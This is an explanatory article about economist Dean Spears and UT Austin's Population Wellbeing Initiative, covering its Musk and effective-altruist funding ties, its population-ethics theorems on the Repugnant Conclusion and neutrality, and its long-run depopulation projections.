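# Dean Spears and the Population Wellbeing Initiative at UT Austin

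## The initiative: its founder, agenda, funders and ties to Oxford

Dean Spears is an economist and demographer who directs the Population Wellbeing Initiative, a research network at the University of Texas at Austin. The network studies falling birth rates, the decline in world population that would follow if they stay low, and the ethics of comparing a larger human future with a smaller one. Outside academia, it is known mostly for its projection that, if birth rates stay low, about four-fifths of all human births have already happened. It may also be known for its link to Elon Musk, whose foundation gave the university $10 million in 2021.

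Demographers summarise birth rates with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. Replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation replaces itself, is about 2.05 children per woman where child mortality is low. It is slightly above two because births include slightly more boys than girls, and some girls die before they can have children. The Austin Chronicle contrasted a society averaging 1.8 children with one averaging 2.1, a difference that hardly anyone would notice at first. But at 1.8, each generation is about 12 percent smaller than the last, and after five generations the number of births has fallen by nearly half. Depopulation is this kind of decline on a world scale, continuing over generations because fertility stays below replacement.

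Whether depopulation would be bad is partly a question for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. The question also interests effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Longtermism is one of the main topics of global priorities research, the academic study of how to use limited resources to do the most good.

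### Spears and r.i.c.e.

Spears is an associate professor of economics with a master's in public affairs and a PhD in economics from Princeton, according to the author biography for *After the Spike*, the 2025 book on depopulation that he wrote with the UT Austin economist Michael Geruso. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as deanspears, he recalled meeting the demographer Diane Coffey during his master's. The two wrote *Where India Goes*, a book about abandoned toilets, stunted development and caste. They also lead r.i.c.e., the Research Institute for Compassionate Economics, a nonprofit that studies the lives of poor people in India, especially young children. Spears is its founding executive director.

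r.i.c.e. does practical work as well as research. At a public hospital in Bahraich, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, it supports a programme of kangaroo mother care for underweight newborns. A parent holds the baby skin to skin to keep it warm, and the mother starts breastfeeding early. An Indian partner organisation hires nurses for this one job, and they go on helping the families by phone and home visit after the baby leaves hospital. In November 2022 GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, granted r.i.c.e. $2,423,199 over five years to keep the programme going.

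In *r.i.c.e. — Newborn Care Program Focused on Kangaroo Mother Care (November 2022)*, GiveWell bases its case for the grant on a cost of about $430 per infant and an estimate that about 35 percent of these infants would otherwise die as newborns. If the programme halves that share, each death averted costs $430 ÷ (0.35 × 0.5), or roughly $2,500. The assumption that it halves deaths is the least certain part of the estimate. The programme's own before-and-after records showed a fall in deaths of about 80 percent, which GiveWell reduced to 50, while a 2016 review of trials elsewhere found a fall of about 30 percent. At 30 percent, each death averted would cost about $4,100. r.i.c.e. had planned a comparison with two similar hospitals, but in late 2023 India began to require ministry approval for foreign-funded research with any health outcomes. In August 2024, GiveWell and r.i.c.e. suspended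 the comparison and moved the unspent money into care.

Spears was respected among effective altruists for work unrelated to population size. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement, interviewed him on its podcast about newborn survival in Uttar Pradesh.

### The network and its agenda

The initiative is a joint project of UT Austin's Population Research Center and its economics department, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations. See Details*, which drew on a Bloomberg investigation. Its founding date is unclear, and the Population Research Center's *Institutes and Centers*, which lists Spears as project lead, does not give one. The initiative claims to have led a many-author statement on population ethics that appeared in 2021, the year of the Musk gift, though it may have attached its name to that work afterwards. It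 was certainly recruiting for a largely self-directed post by October 2022, according to *Postdoctoral Scholar- University of Texas, Austin* (2022), a job notice on the site of CSDE, a demography centre at the University of Washington. Bloomberg was still calling the group new in August 2023.

The initiative focuses on fertility and parenting. It notes on its website that many women want two or more children but expect to have fewer because of economic and social constraints. It also asks what would happen to later generations if low fertility led to lasting population decline. The group uses standards from population ethics to judge the answer and to evaluate policies whose effects span generations.

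Some of the fertility research is unrelated to the far future. Geruso, Melissa LoPalo and Spears used survey data on 2.8 million women in 62 countries to test the common belief that women's fertility drops sharply at 35. They found no sharp drop at that age. The ability to conceive falls about as fast in the late twenties as in the thirties, and they attribute the apparent drop at 35 to an error in how researchers usually calculate the rates for each age. Another paper examines South India, where birth rates are low although few women have paid jobs. In 2016, 18 Indian states had a total fertility rate below 2 and fewer than 40 percent of women in the labour force, a combination found in no country. This pattern is hard to reconcile with theories that explain low fertility mainly by the pull of women's careers.

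The initiative also does a smaller amount of work on animal welfare. Kevin Kuruc and Jonathan McFadden (2023) added farm animals' wellbeing to an economic model of climate change and found that the harm to the animals far outweighed the harm from emissions. Beef is worse for the climate than poultry, but poultry involves far more animals. Beef came out as more harmful to society only when they cut the weight on animal suffering to 1 percent of its starting value and also raised climate damages about 35-fold. The result depends on their assumption that farm animals' lives are worse than not existing, which they concede nobody can test.

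The staff is unusual for a population centre because it includes several philosophers alongside the economists and demographers. The Population Wellbeing Initiative's *People* list gives Kuruc, a macroeconomist who left a post at the University of Oklahoma, as managing director, and Mark Budolfson, who works on ethics and environmental policy, as assistant director. Christian Tarsney and Johan Gustafsson are philosophers who work on decision theory and population ethics. Sangita Vyas, an economist at Hunter College in New York, studies health in India and is a co-author of the long-range projections. The list still gives Spears's title as assistant professor, omits Geruso, and describes some moves planned for 2022 as still to come, so these titles are a guide to the group's first few years and may not match its staff in 2026. Simon & Schuster's page for the 2025 book *After the Spike* still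 identifies Spears as the initiative's director.

### The Musk gift

The Musk Foundation's tax filings record $10 million to UT Austin in 2021, its largest gift to higher education, for the stated purpose of supporting "research programs". Bloomberg connected that money to the initiative in August 2023, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen demographers and several academic documents, according to The College Fix, a news site about American universities. The link is hard to doubt. The Austin Chronicle also covered the donation in a later article about Spears, quoting a single comment from Musk, "I care very much." NDTV, retelling Bloomberg's story, wrote that Musk gave the $10 million for the initiative, but the university has not confirmed how much of the money the initiative received. It declined to comment, citing Texas law on donor privacy.

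NDTV, citing Bloomberg, reported that Musk also paid for the initiative's two-day conference in October 2022, and that the group did not tell the academics who flew in about his funding.

The argument about disclosure became public the next September, after Spears published a New York Times opinion article on what happens once world population peaks. Olivia Nater writes for Population Connection, an American advocacy group that considers the present population too large for the planet. Nater (2023), in *Revealed*, objected that the article, the draft paper behind it and the initiative's website all omitted Musk's funding. Spears does not seem to have replied publicly.

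The complaint has some force, because Musk is probably the most famous person alive to warn of population collapse, and a newspaper reader weighing a similar warning from a professor would want to know that Musk had given money to the professor's centre. But Nater also wrote that Musk had funded the research itself, whereas Bloomberg's evidence links the gift to the centre and not to any particular paper. She was right that the paper had not yet passed peer review, but PLOS One published it a few months later, in April, as *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024).

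Sophie Alexander, a Bloomberg reporter who had spoken to roughly two dozen demographers and other experts, made a harsher charge. In posts reprinted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2024), she wrote that academics with Musk's funding were "injecting fear into the conversation", and that experts had called the work "not good demography". In the posts, she does not name the experts or identify any mistake in the work. The posts are better evidence of the profession's unease about Musk than of a flaw in the projections.

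Spears and Musk agree that the trend in birth rates is dangerous and that too few people have noticed. They disagree on method and on most of the politics. Musk has dismissed the United Nations' population projections as "utter nonsense" and proposed multiplying last year's births by life expectancy instead. That calculation gives the size at which a population would eventually settle if the number of births never changed. Spears and his co-authors use the standard cohort-component method, which projects each age group forward using its own birth and death rates.

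Musk has called population collapse a much bigger risk than global warming. Spears and Geruso argue that cutting emissions is urgent and that a shrinking population would come too late to help much.

Alexander reported that conservative lawmakers were already citing population as a reason to restrict abortion. Spears told The Austin Chronicle that he is pro-choice because it is wrong to force anyone to have a baby, and that bans do not change the long-run path of birth rates. He and the economist Nicholas Lawson have built a model in which a ban can reduce the number of children women have over a lifetime. More women have an unplanned child when young, and some of them lose education or earnings and then choose a smaller family than they otherwise would have. A ban can also increase the number of children if the additional unplanned births outweigh this effect, but in either case it is likely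 to leave women worse off. Lawson and Spears found no significant association between legal abortion and birth rates across countries, though they offer this simple comparison as motivation for the model, not as proof.

The sharpest conflict is over foreign aid. Musk's Department of Government Efficiency shut down the US Agency for International Development, which had helped feed mothers in India and had paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys. Spears said those surveys are the only source anyone uses for India and other countries without complete birth and death records. The initiative's study of how heat affects birth rates used 142 rounds of them. When The Austin Chronicle asked Spears what he would tell Musk in a couple of sentences, he said, "Let's make sure the Demographic and Health Surveys are healthy."

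This is evidence against the suspicion that Musk bought the group's conclusions. His gift may still have influenced what the group chose to study, and a donor who cares about birth rates gets most of what he wants if more people study them.

### Money from effective altruist funders

The grant records give little support to critics who treat the initiative as a project of effective altruism as much as of Musk. No grant to the initiative itself has come to light from GiveWell or from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest funder. GiveWell's $2.4 million went to r.i.c.e. for newborn care.

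The closest candidate for a funder of the initiative is Longview Philanthropy, a London organisation that advises donors interested in the long-term future. Donald writes in *It's not science*, citing Bloomberg, that Spears received $383,000 from Longview. She does not say what the money was for, so it may or may not have paid for the initiative's work.

Open Philanthropy has funded work at UT Austin, but on other subjects. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of its money, lists $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building led by Tarsney and Brad Knox. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* dates the gift to December 2024. A further $1.65 million in May 2025 was for computer scientist Scott Aaronson's work on AI safety and the theory of computation. Tarsney is the only visible connection between either grant and the initiative.

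### The Global Priorities Institute

The group's ideas were much closer to effective altruism than one would guess from its funding, and the connection was mainly through Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute opened at the university in 2018 for philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how to do the most good, judged impartially. Its funding was quite different from the Texas group's. Open Philanthropy gave it six general-support grants worth about $17.6 million in total.

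Several people belonged to both the initiative and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The institute's list of publications identifies Spears and Kuruc as research affiliates and Tarsney as staff. The initiative lists Tarsney as a senior research fellow in Austin and an affiliate at Oxford. Kuruc introduced himself on the Effective Altruism Forum as "an academic economist doing global priorities research".

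They also wrote together. The 2021 statement on population ethics lists Spears, Kuruc and Tarsney as authors alongside Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of the philosophers who did most to develop longtermism. Kuruc and the Oxford economist Loren Fryxell wrote a paper on whether a larger population simply makes history happen faster. Some of the overlap exists only because the institute also listed work by its affiliates. It listed the PLOS One projections, for example, although none of the four authors was on its staff.

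The Population Wellbeing Initiative had its own place on the opening panel of the Global Priorities Institute's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* in June 2023, where the leaders of six research groups explained what they study. The other five groups were the host institute, EA Psychologists, the Legal Priorities Project, the Wild Animal Welfare Program and the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. Later that day Spears and three colleagues held a symposium to persuade the audience that depopulation should be one of its priorities. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, the same summer that *After the Spike* was published.

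## Population ethics: what the group has argued and proved

The group's case that depopulation would be a loss depends partly on how one ranks populations of different sizes. Total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person. The two rankings agree when the number of people is fixed, because dividing every sum by the same number doesn't change their order, but they can disagree when a choice affects how many people exist.

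Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people living at a wellbeing of 10, which is a decent life, with 101 people living at 1, barely surviving in poverty. The totals are 100 and 101, so the larger, poorer population is better according to total utilitarianism. The averages are 10 and 1, so the smaller population is better according to average utilitarianism.

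Under total utilitarianism, this trade has no limit. However good the lives in the smaller population, enough lives just above zero will add up to more wellbeing. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population whose lives are "barely worth living" would be better.

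Average utilitarianism has its own problem, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding 100 people at 1 to the ten people at 10 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than no life at all, lowers it only to 9. Average utilitarianism therefore implies that it is better to add the one person who suffers.

A critical-level theory subtracts a fixed level from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. With that level at 2, each of the 101 people at 1 counts as −1, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. But 100 people at 1 then count as −100 and one person at −1 counts as only −3, which brings back the Sadistic Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no ranking avoids both conclusions and also meets certain other attractive conditions. Sakamoto constructed a ranking that avoids both and meets the standard axioms of population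 economics, but under it, adding a single person at zero to a flourishing population can sharply reduce the population's value.

### The 2021 statement

In April 2021, 29 economists, philosophers and others asked the field to stop treating avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as its main goal, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021). They agreed that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate, and that ethics may be coherent even though many plausible principles lead to it. They also agreed that a theory's other properties matter, perhaps decisively.

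They neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they take no position on population policy. They also leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour, but they object to making it a requirement.

The signatories included John Broome, Yew-Kwang Ng and Torbjörn Tännsjö, who had worked on these problems for decades. Alexander Berger and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy also signed, as did Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours. Spears was the corresponding author, but the Rutgers bioethics centre CPLB credited Budolfson with leading the effort (*Mark Budolfson leads 29-author statement on the Repugnant Conclusion*, 2021). None of the printed affiliations includes the Population Wellbeing Initiative.

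The signatories disagree about why the three points are true. Some distrust the intuition behind the word "repugnant", because nobody can picture such large numbers and because readers may imagine a life barely worth living as a bad life. Others take the impossibility proofs as arguments for the conclusion. Some doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough to give the conclusion a definite meaning. Others point out that the conclusion requires populations of unlimited size, which no real decision involves.

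Critics said that the statement's format, a list of distinguished names with little new argument, looked like an appeal to authority, and that thirty equally prominent people might have signed an opposing statement. Some also complained that it proposed no better line of research. Spears replied that the statement's first point is a substantive position in population ethics and that joint statements are common in fields that economists share with others. Defenders added that the arguments were old and that the field had not responded to them.

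The critics are right that 29 signatures do not measure opinion in the field, because nobody surveyed the rest of it. But the signatures do show that serious experts can accept a theory with this implication, which the name "Repugnant Conclusion" makes hard to see. Researchers kept looking for ways to avoid the conclusion. Five months later, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, still treated avoiding the repugnant and sadistic conclusions as well-established aims. Susumu Cato had signed the statement, but the paper does not contradict it, because the statement allows that avoidance may be desirable.

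### When new people join an existing population

Spears and Budolfson, two of the signatories, made a stronger argument in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021). They noticed that the usual formal definitions of the repugnant conclusion compare two complete populations with nobody in common. Real choices always involve some people who are part of the world whatever we do, including everyone who has already died. When some people exist either way, average utilitarianism leads to repugnant choices too.

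Suppose that one million people live at −10 and that nothing we do affects them. Adding ten people at +100 raises the average to about −9.999. Adding 10,000 people at +1 raises it to about −9.891. On average utilitarianism the second addition is better, although it swaps ten superb lives for many mediocre ones. If N people already live at an average of b, then adding n people at u changes the average by

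n(u − b) ÷ (N + n).

Ten people who are each 110 above the existing average raise it less than 10,000 people who are each 11 above it.

Total utilitarianism gives the same ranking here, since 10,000 is more than 1,000. Spears and Budolfson give an example where the two views differ. Ten people have a wellbeing of −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. The resulting averages are −0.5 and about −0.01, so average utilitarianism favours adding the 10,000 people whose lives are barely above zero. Total utilitarianism favours adding the ten good lives, which raise total wellbeing by 90 rather than 0.01.

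Their main theorem extends this to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, Arrhenius's name for a worse case in which the barely good lives come with many lives of terrible suffering. The theorem relies on an axiom called Aggregation, under which a fixed group's effect on the overall evaluation shrinks towards zero as the rest of the population grows. It also needs a weak condition about populations in which everyone is equally well off, for example that a larger and better-off one is better than a smaller and worse-off one when all the lives are good.

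The proof uses Aggregation twice. It starts with an unaffected population living slightly below the "barely worth living" level, which is so large that adding the wonderful lives hardly matters. The alternative instead adds so many barely good lives that they outweigh both the unaffected population and the people who suffer. This makes the alternative about as good as a larger population in which everyone lives at a slightly higher level, so it ranks above adding the wonderful lives.

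This theorem does not cover critical-level theories, because they fail the condition about equal populations. With a critical level of 5, 100 people at 2 count as −300 and ten people at 1 as −40, so the smaller, worse-off population ranks higher. Nor does it cover maximin, which ranks populations only by their worst-off person, because maximin violates Aggregation. For theories like these, Spears and Budolfson prove a further result that allows the tiny benefits to go to people who exist anyway. Every ranking they know of in population economics then implies that, in some cases, creating terrible lives and giving many other people a small gain each is better than creating wonderful lives.

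They conclude that a feature shared by all the theories cannot help anyone choose between them. Even if that feature counts against every theory, policymakers still have to rank outcomes somehow, so the old objection does not return.

A better reply is that total utilitarianism gives the repugnant verdict whatever the unaffected population is like, while average utilitarianism gives it only when that population is worse off, on average, than the people with barely good lives. If the million people were at +10 instead of −10, adding 10,000 people at +1 would lower the average, while adding ten at +100 would raise it. The argument refutes the claim that average utilitarianism never leads to such choices, but it does not show that average utilitarianism leads to them as often as total utilitarianism does, or in circumstances as realistic.

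Spears and Budolfson also argue that the dispute matters less for policy than for theory. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, report that total and average standards often recommend the same policies, even when the policies change population size. They expect exceptions and suggest that economists test each policy under both standards.

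### Average utilitarianism in a large world

Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, then both at the Global Priorities Institute, proved in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) that average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level theory as the unaffected population grows. In the formula above, when N is enormous, N + n is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on n(u − b). A critical-level theory gives the same ranking if its critical level is b, the average wellbeing of the people and animals our choices do not affect.

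The effect can change which option average utilitarianism favours. In an example from the paper, ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarianism favours raising the ten billion to 2, however many new people we could create. But if there is also a vast unaffected population with an average wellbeing of 0, creating new people becomes the better option once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, because each adds 1.5 units of wellbeing, while raising the ten billion adds ten billion units in total.

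Tarsney and Thomas argue that the unaffected population, which includes past humans and other animals, is much larger than the present human population. Average utilitarians would then have to give much more weight to the size of the future, as longtermists already do. But whether extra people make the world better or worse still depends on the unaffected population's average welfare. If most past lives were short and hard, or if wild animals count and mostly suffer, most future human lives would raise the average. If the unaffected population is doing well, a larger future could count as a loss.

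It seems odd that the value of having a child today should depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived. The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed avoiding this by dividing people into groups and adding up the groups' averages. In a paper on the Population Wellbeing Initiative's site, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply that such a view can favour an outcome in which the same people exist but everyone is worse off. For example, two people with a wellbeing of 10 in one group score 10, while the same two with a wellbeing of 9 in separate groups score 18.

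### The dominance theorem

Weaknesses in the alternatives are not yet a reason to accept an additive theory. Johan Gustafsson, Spears and Stéphane Zuber offer a direct argument in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, a working paper from the Population Wellbeing Initiative. They start from two axioms about risky choices:

- **Social dominance:** if one policy turns out better for society than another however events go, it is the better policy.
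- **Individual dominance:** if a policy gives people at least as good a chance of reaching every level of wellbeing, and gives someone a better one, it is the better policy. The authors apply this only to people who are certain to exist, so it never compares a life with non-existence, and only where certain correlations between people's fortunes stay the same.

Imagine a table with a row for each way events could go and a column for each person. Social dominance constrains how one compares rows, and individual dominance how one compares columns. Together with the paper's other assumptions, they require adding up across both. In the notation economists use for critical-level theories, the value of a policy takes the form

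V = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ [g(uᵢₛ) − g(c)].

Here pₛ is the probability of outcome s, uᵢₛ is the wellbeing of person i in that outcome, and the inner sum covers everyone who exists in it. The critical level c is the wellbeing at which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. The function g can give more weight to gains for the badly off. Total utilitarianism is the case where g leaves wellbeing unchanged and c is zero.

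An egalitarian would reject individual dominance. Suppose we can choose between two coin tosses. The first decides whether two people both do well or both do badly, and the second decides which one of them does well. Each person has an even chance of doing well under either toss. Many egalitarians prefer the first because it leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. The restriction on correlations keeps the axiom from ruling out that preference directly. But the formula gives both tosses the same value, so an egalitarian who accepts all the premises has to abandon the preference.

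Someone who thinks that certain populations are incomparable would object to a different premise, that every pair of policies can be ranked. A formula that gives each policy a single number assumes this. Harvey Lederman, Tarsney and Spears study a theory that allows incomparability by using a range of critical levels instead of one. If the range runs from 0 to 5, adding a person at 3 makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. They show that the range shrinks to a single level if one adds a principle called Negative Dominance, which says that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Keeping a wider range therefore means rejecting a principle that is hard to deny.

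Gustafsson and Spears have a related result about completeness. They assume that people who exist with the same wellbeing in both populations should not affect how the two are ranked, and that populations of equal size are always comparable. Given some further axioms, a utilitarian ranking must either be complete or allow no comparisons between populations of different sizes. Using a range of critical levels allows only some of these comparisons, so anyone who takes that view must reject one of the further axioms.

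### Whether future lives count for their own sake

None of these theorems determines the critical level, and the ethics of depopulation depends on it. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of creating one extra person with a wellbeing of 6, and g is the identity function. The policy's value is +2 if the critical level is 2, and −1 if it is 8.

Spears and Geruso argue in *After the Spike* that good lives are worth having in the world for their own sake. In *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Spears said that "there's goodness in good lives" and that depopulation would mean losing them. Separately, he thinks that people on balance benefit one another. He defends a stable population instead of depopulation, which might mean eight billion people or four billion. He and Geruso do not tell anyone to have children, but they think society may be making a mistake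 by not making parenthood easier for people who want it.

This argument assumes that creating a happy person can make the world better, which many philosophers deny. It does not require total utilitarianism, only a critical level below the wellbeing that most future people would have. Nor does it require the Repugnant Conclusion, because it concerns good lives, not barely tolerable ones. In *Utilitarianism*, a critique of pro-natalism, John Q (2026) observes that most explicit debate about population is among utilitarians, broadly defined, while theories such as John Rawls's avoid the question.

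On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the attitude as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If he is right, the lives that depopulation prevents are no loss in themselves.

As Kuruc and colleagues explain, Broome found a serious problem with this neutrality. If adding a person with wellbeing 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with wellbeing 8, then the two larger worlds must be equally good. But the only difference between them is that the added person is better off in the second, so the second is better. Neutrality over a range of wellbeing therefore contradicts very modest assumptions.

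Counting only the people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared leads to a circle. Kuruc and colleagues give this example, where a dash means that the person does not exist:

| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 9 | – |
| Person 2 | 10 | – | 11 |
| Person 3 | – | 9 | 0 |

X beats Y because of person 1, Y beats Z because of person 3, and Z beats X because of person 2. In practice, a view that counts only people who will exist whatever we choose also leaves out nearly everyone in the further future, because almost any large policy changes when couples conceive, and so which children they have.

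Defenders of neutrality can drop the claim that the outcomes are equally good and make a claim about what is permitted instead. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* sets out a rule on which one may always decline to add people if adding them would not benefit anyone who will exist anyway. What the rule permits depends on the whole set of options, and it avoids some versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. But it forbids adding people, however happy, when adding nobody is the single best option for those who will exist anyway. It could then be wrong to create any number of excellent lives because doing so would require a small sacrifice from existing people. This is a serious drawback, though someone who finds a duty to create people absurd may accept it.

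Surveys suggest that most people are not neutral about creating new lives. In a 2020 study, Spears described a couple with two children who were unsure about having a third. He asked participants whether various facts would be an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. In two samples, of 232 and 186 people, about 74 percent said that an especially happy life was a reason for having the child and that an unhappy life was a reason against.

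Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, argues that the study does not test what it claims to. Participants might have counted the child's happiness as a reason to have the child because it would bring joy to the family, or for religious reasons. Learning that the child would be happy might also just remove the couple's worries, or the happiness might only outweigh the bad things in any life, without being a reason to create the child. Participants had no way to express these distinctions. In two further studies by Spears, which used a scale of life quality, no more than about 47 percent of participants counted even the best life as a reason in favour. In one of these studies, Spears told some participants that everyone else would be equally well off whether or not the couple had the child. This made no difference to the results, which weakens the point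 about family joy but not Aaron's other objections.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, from nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People judged it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They cared about both total and average wellbeing, and thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. They preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average wellbeing, but when prompted to reflect, they more strongly preferred better total wellbeing.

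So person-affecting philosophers cannot easily claim that common sense supports neutrality. But few would accept the participants' verdict on the miserable world, which is a reason to be cautious about the participants' intuition that creating happy people is good.

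## Depopulation: the projections and the estimated costs

If good lives are worth having for their own sake, the loss from depopulation depends on how many good lives it would prevent. Spears, Vyas, Gage Weston and Geruso estimated that number in their 2024 PLOS One paper by extending the United Nations' population projection, which ends in 2100, by several centuries.

### How the projection works

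The model sorts the people of 236 countries and territories by sex and five-year age group, then moves forward five years at a time. In each step, people die at the rate for their age and sex, and the survivors move up a group. Women of childbearing age have babies at the rate for their age, and the babies become the new youngest group.

Until 2100, Spears and colleagues use the birth and death rates from the UN's medium projection. After that, they choose one total fertility rate for the whole world. Each country's birth rates move towards it by 3 percent every five years, while life expectancy rises to 100. They leave out migration because it barely changes the world total. The results are similar if convergence is faster or slower. They are also similar if life expectancy reaches 120, partly because most of the added years come after childbearing age.

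The early part of such a projection is fairly reliable because of population momentum. Most of the people who will become parents over the next 25 years are already alive, so population size responds slowly even to a sudden change in birth rates. In *With a Whimper*, a book chapter addressed to longtermists, Geruso and Spears report that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was off by only 3.6 percent. Momentum does little to make projections for 2200 reliable, because the people who will be having children then have not been born yet.

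### Four-fifths of all births

In the main scenario, global fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and only about 26 billion more would follow. In the chapter's words, humanity would be "four-fifths over". The UN estimates that yearly births already peaked in 2014, although the population will keep growing for decades.

At a fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, compared with a replacement rate of 2.05, each generation is 1.66 ÷ 2.05, or 0.81, times the size of the one before. After ten generations, the number of births falls to 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 percent, of its starting level. Even if the decline never ended, the total number of births would be finite, at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times the size of the first generation.

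Geruso and Spears compare several fertility rates, each of which is already normal somewhere. For scale, there were about 135 million births in 2022.

| Long-run fertility rate | Where it was normal in about 2023 | Share of all births already past | Year births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2345 |
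| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2280 |

They conclude that the exact fertility rate hardly matters as long as it stays well below two. That is true of the share of all births that have already happened, but the rate greatly affects how long people have to respond. Births take 380 years longer to fall below 10 million at a rate of 1.8 than at 1.2.

The four-fifths figure also assumes that fertility never recovers. Spears and colleagues ran other scenarios in which it returns to replacement and the population stabilises. If the return begins in 2125, the world settles at about 8 billion people. If it begins in 2175, after a period of very low fertility, the world could settle at 2 to 4 billion. Starting from a fertility rate of 1.66, each generation of delay makes the eventual population about 19 percent smaller.

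All of these results show only what would happen if fertility followed a given path. The paper states that its scenarios "are not predictions for the future" and that the method was never meant to describe a very small human population. Nater, the Population Connection writer who objected to the Musk funding, called far-future projections "essentially guesswork". She also complained that the graphic in The New York Times hid the decline's 2,000-year timescale.

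Most of the fall in the graphic comes early, so the complaint about it is weak. At a fertility rate of 1.66, births drop from 135 million a year to 20 million by about 2345. But Nater is right that nobody can forecast birth rates centuries ahead, and the assumed fertility rate largely determines the projected population. When the UN projected world population to 2300 in 2004, it chose fertility rates that were "all very close to replacement level", according to *Dimensions of global population projections*, and its central result was a stable population of about 9 billion.

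Recent birth rates have mostly been lower than expected. The PLOS One paper used Mexico as its example of a birth rate of 1.8, but Mexico's rate had fallen to 1.6 by 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world is probably already below replacement, which they put at about 2.2 globally because more children die in poor countries. The UN expects the world to fall below replacement about two decades from now, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The UN also assumes that fertility will partly recover in countries where it is very low, which Fernández-Villaverde says "does not make a lot of sense", as quoted in Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*. If he is right, the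 projection starts its long decline from too high a point.

### Whether birth rates recover

The best test uses completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives, because it doesn't depend on when women have their children. The yearly total fertility rate can fall just because women are delaying births, and then rise again when they have those children.

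Spears and colleagues found that completed fertility among women born since 1950 had fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records and had not returned to 2 in any of them. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) updates the count to 24 countries, with none back to 2.1. The number may have dropped because the earlier count treated Scotland as a country, while Geruso and Spears now count only the United Kingdom.

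This is good evidence that low fertility lasts for decades, but the record is short for a claim about centuries. Women born after about 1980 are still having children or have only just stopped, so the test covers women born over a span of at most 30 years. Starting with women born in 1950 also leaves out most mothers of the postwar baby boom, the one large rise in modern birth rates.

The United States is a partial counterexample. Completed fertility fell to about 2.0 for American women born in the 1950s, then rose to about 2.2 for those born in the early 1970s, according to *The US Has One of the Highest Fertility Rates Among Peer Countries* (2026). Because the rate never fell below 1.9, the United States isn't in the count. The recovery is unlikely to last. In a brief on work by the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026)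 shows that younger American women are falling further behind earlier generations in the number of children they have had by the same age, and that the gap is too large to make up easily.

Another objection comes from evolutionary biology. Children of large families tend to have larger families themselves, so groups with high fertility should eventually make up most of the population and push the birth rate back up. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in 2019. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, replied with a model of two groups. Women in the high-fertility group have F daughters each, and each daughter keeps her mother's habits with probability p. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

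p × F < 1.

If women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and each daughter has an 80 percent chance of staying in the group, then each woman has an average of 0.96 daughters who stay. In the paper's example, the population declines even though some children of the low-fertility group join the high-fertility one.

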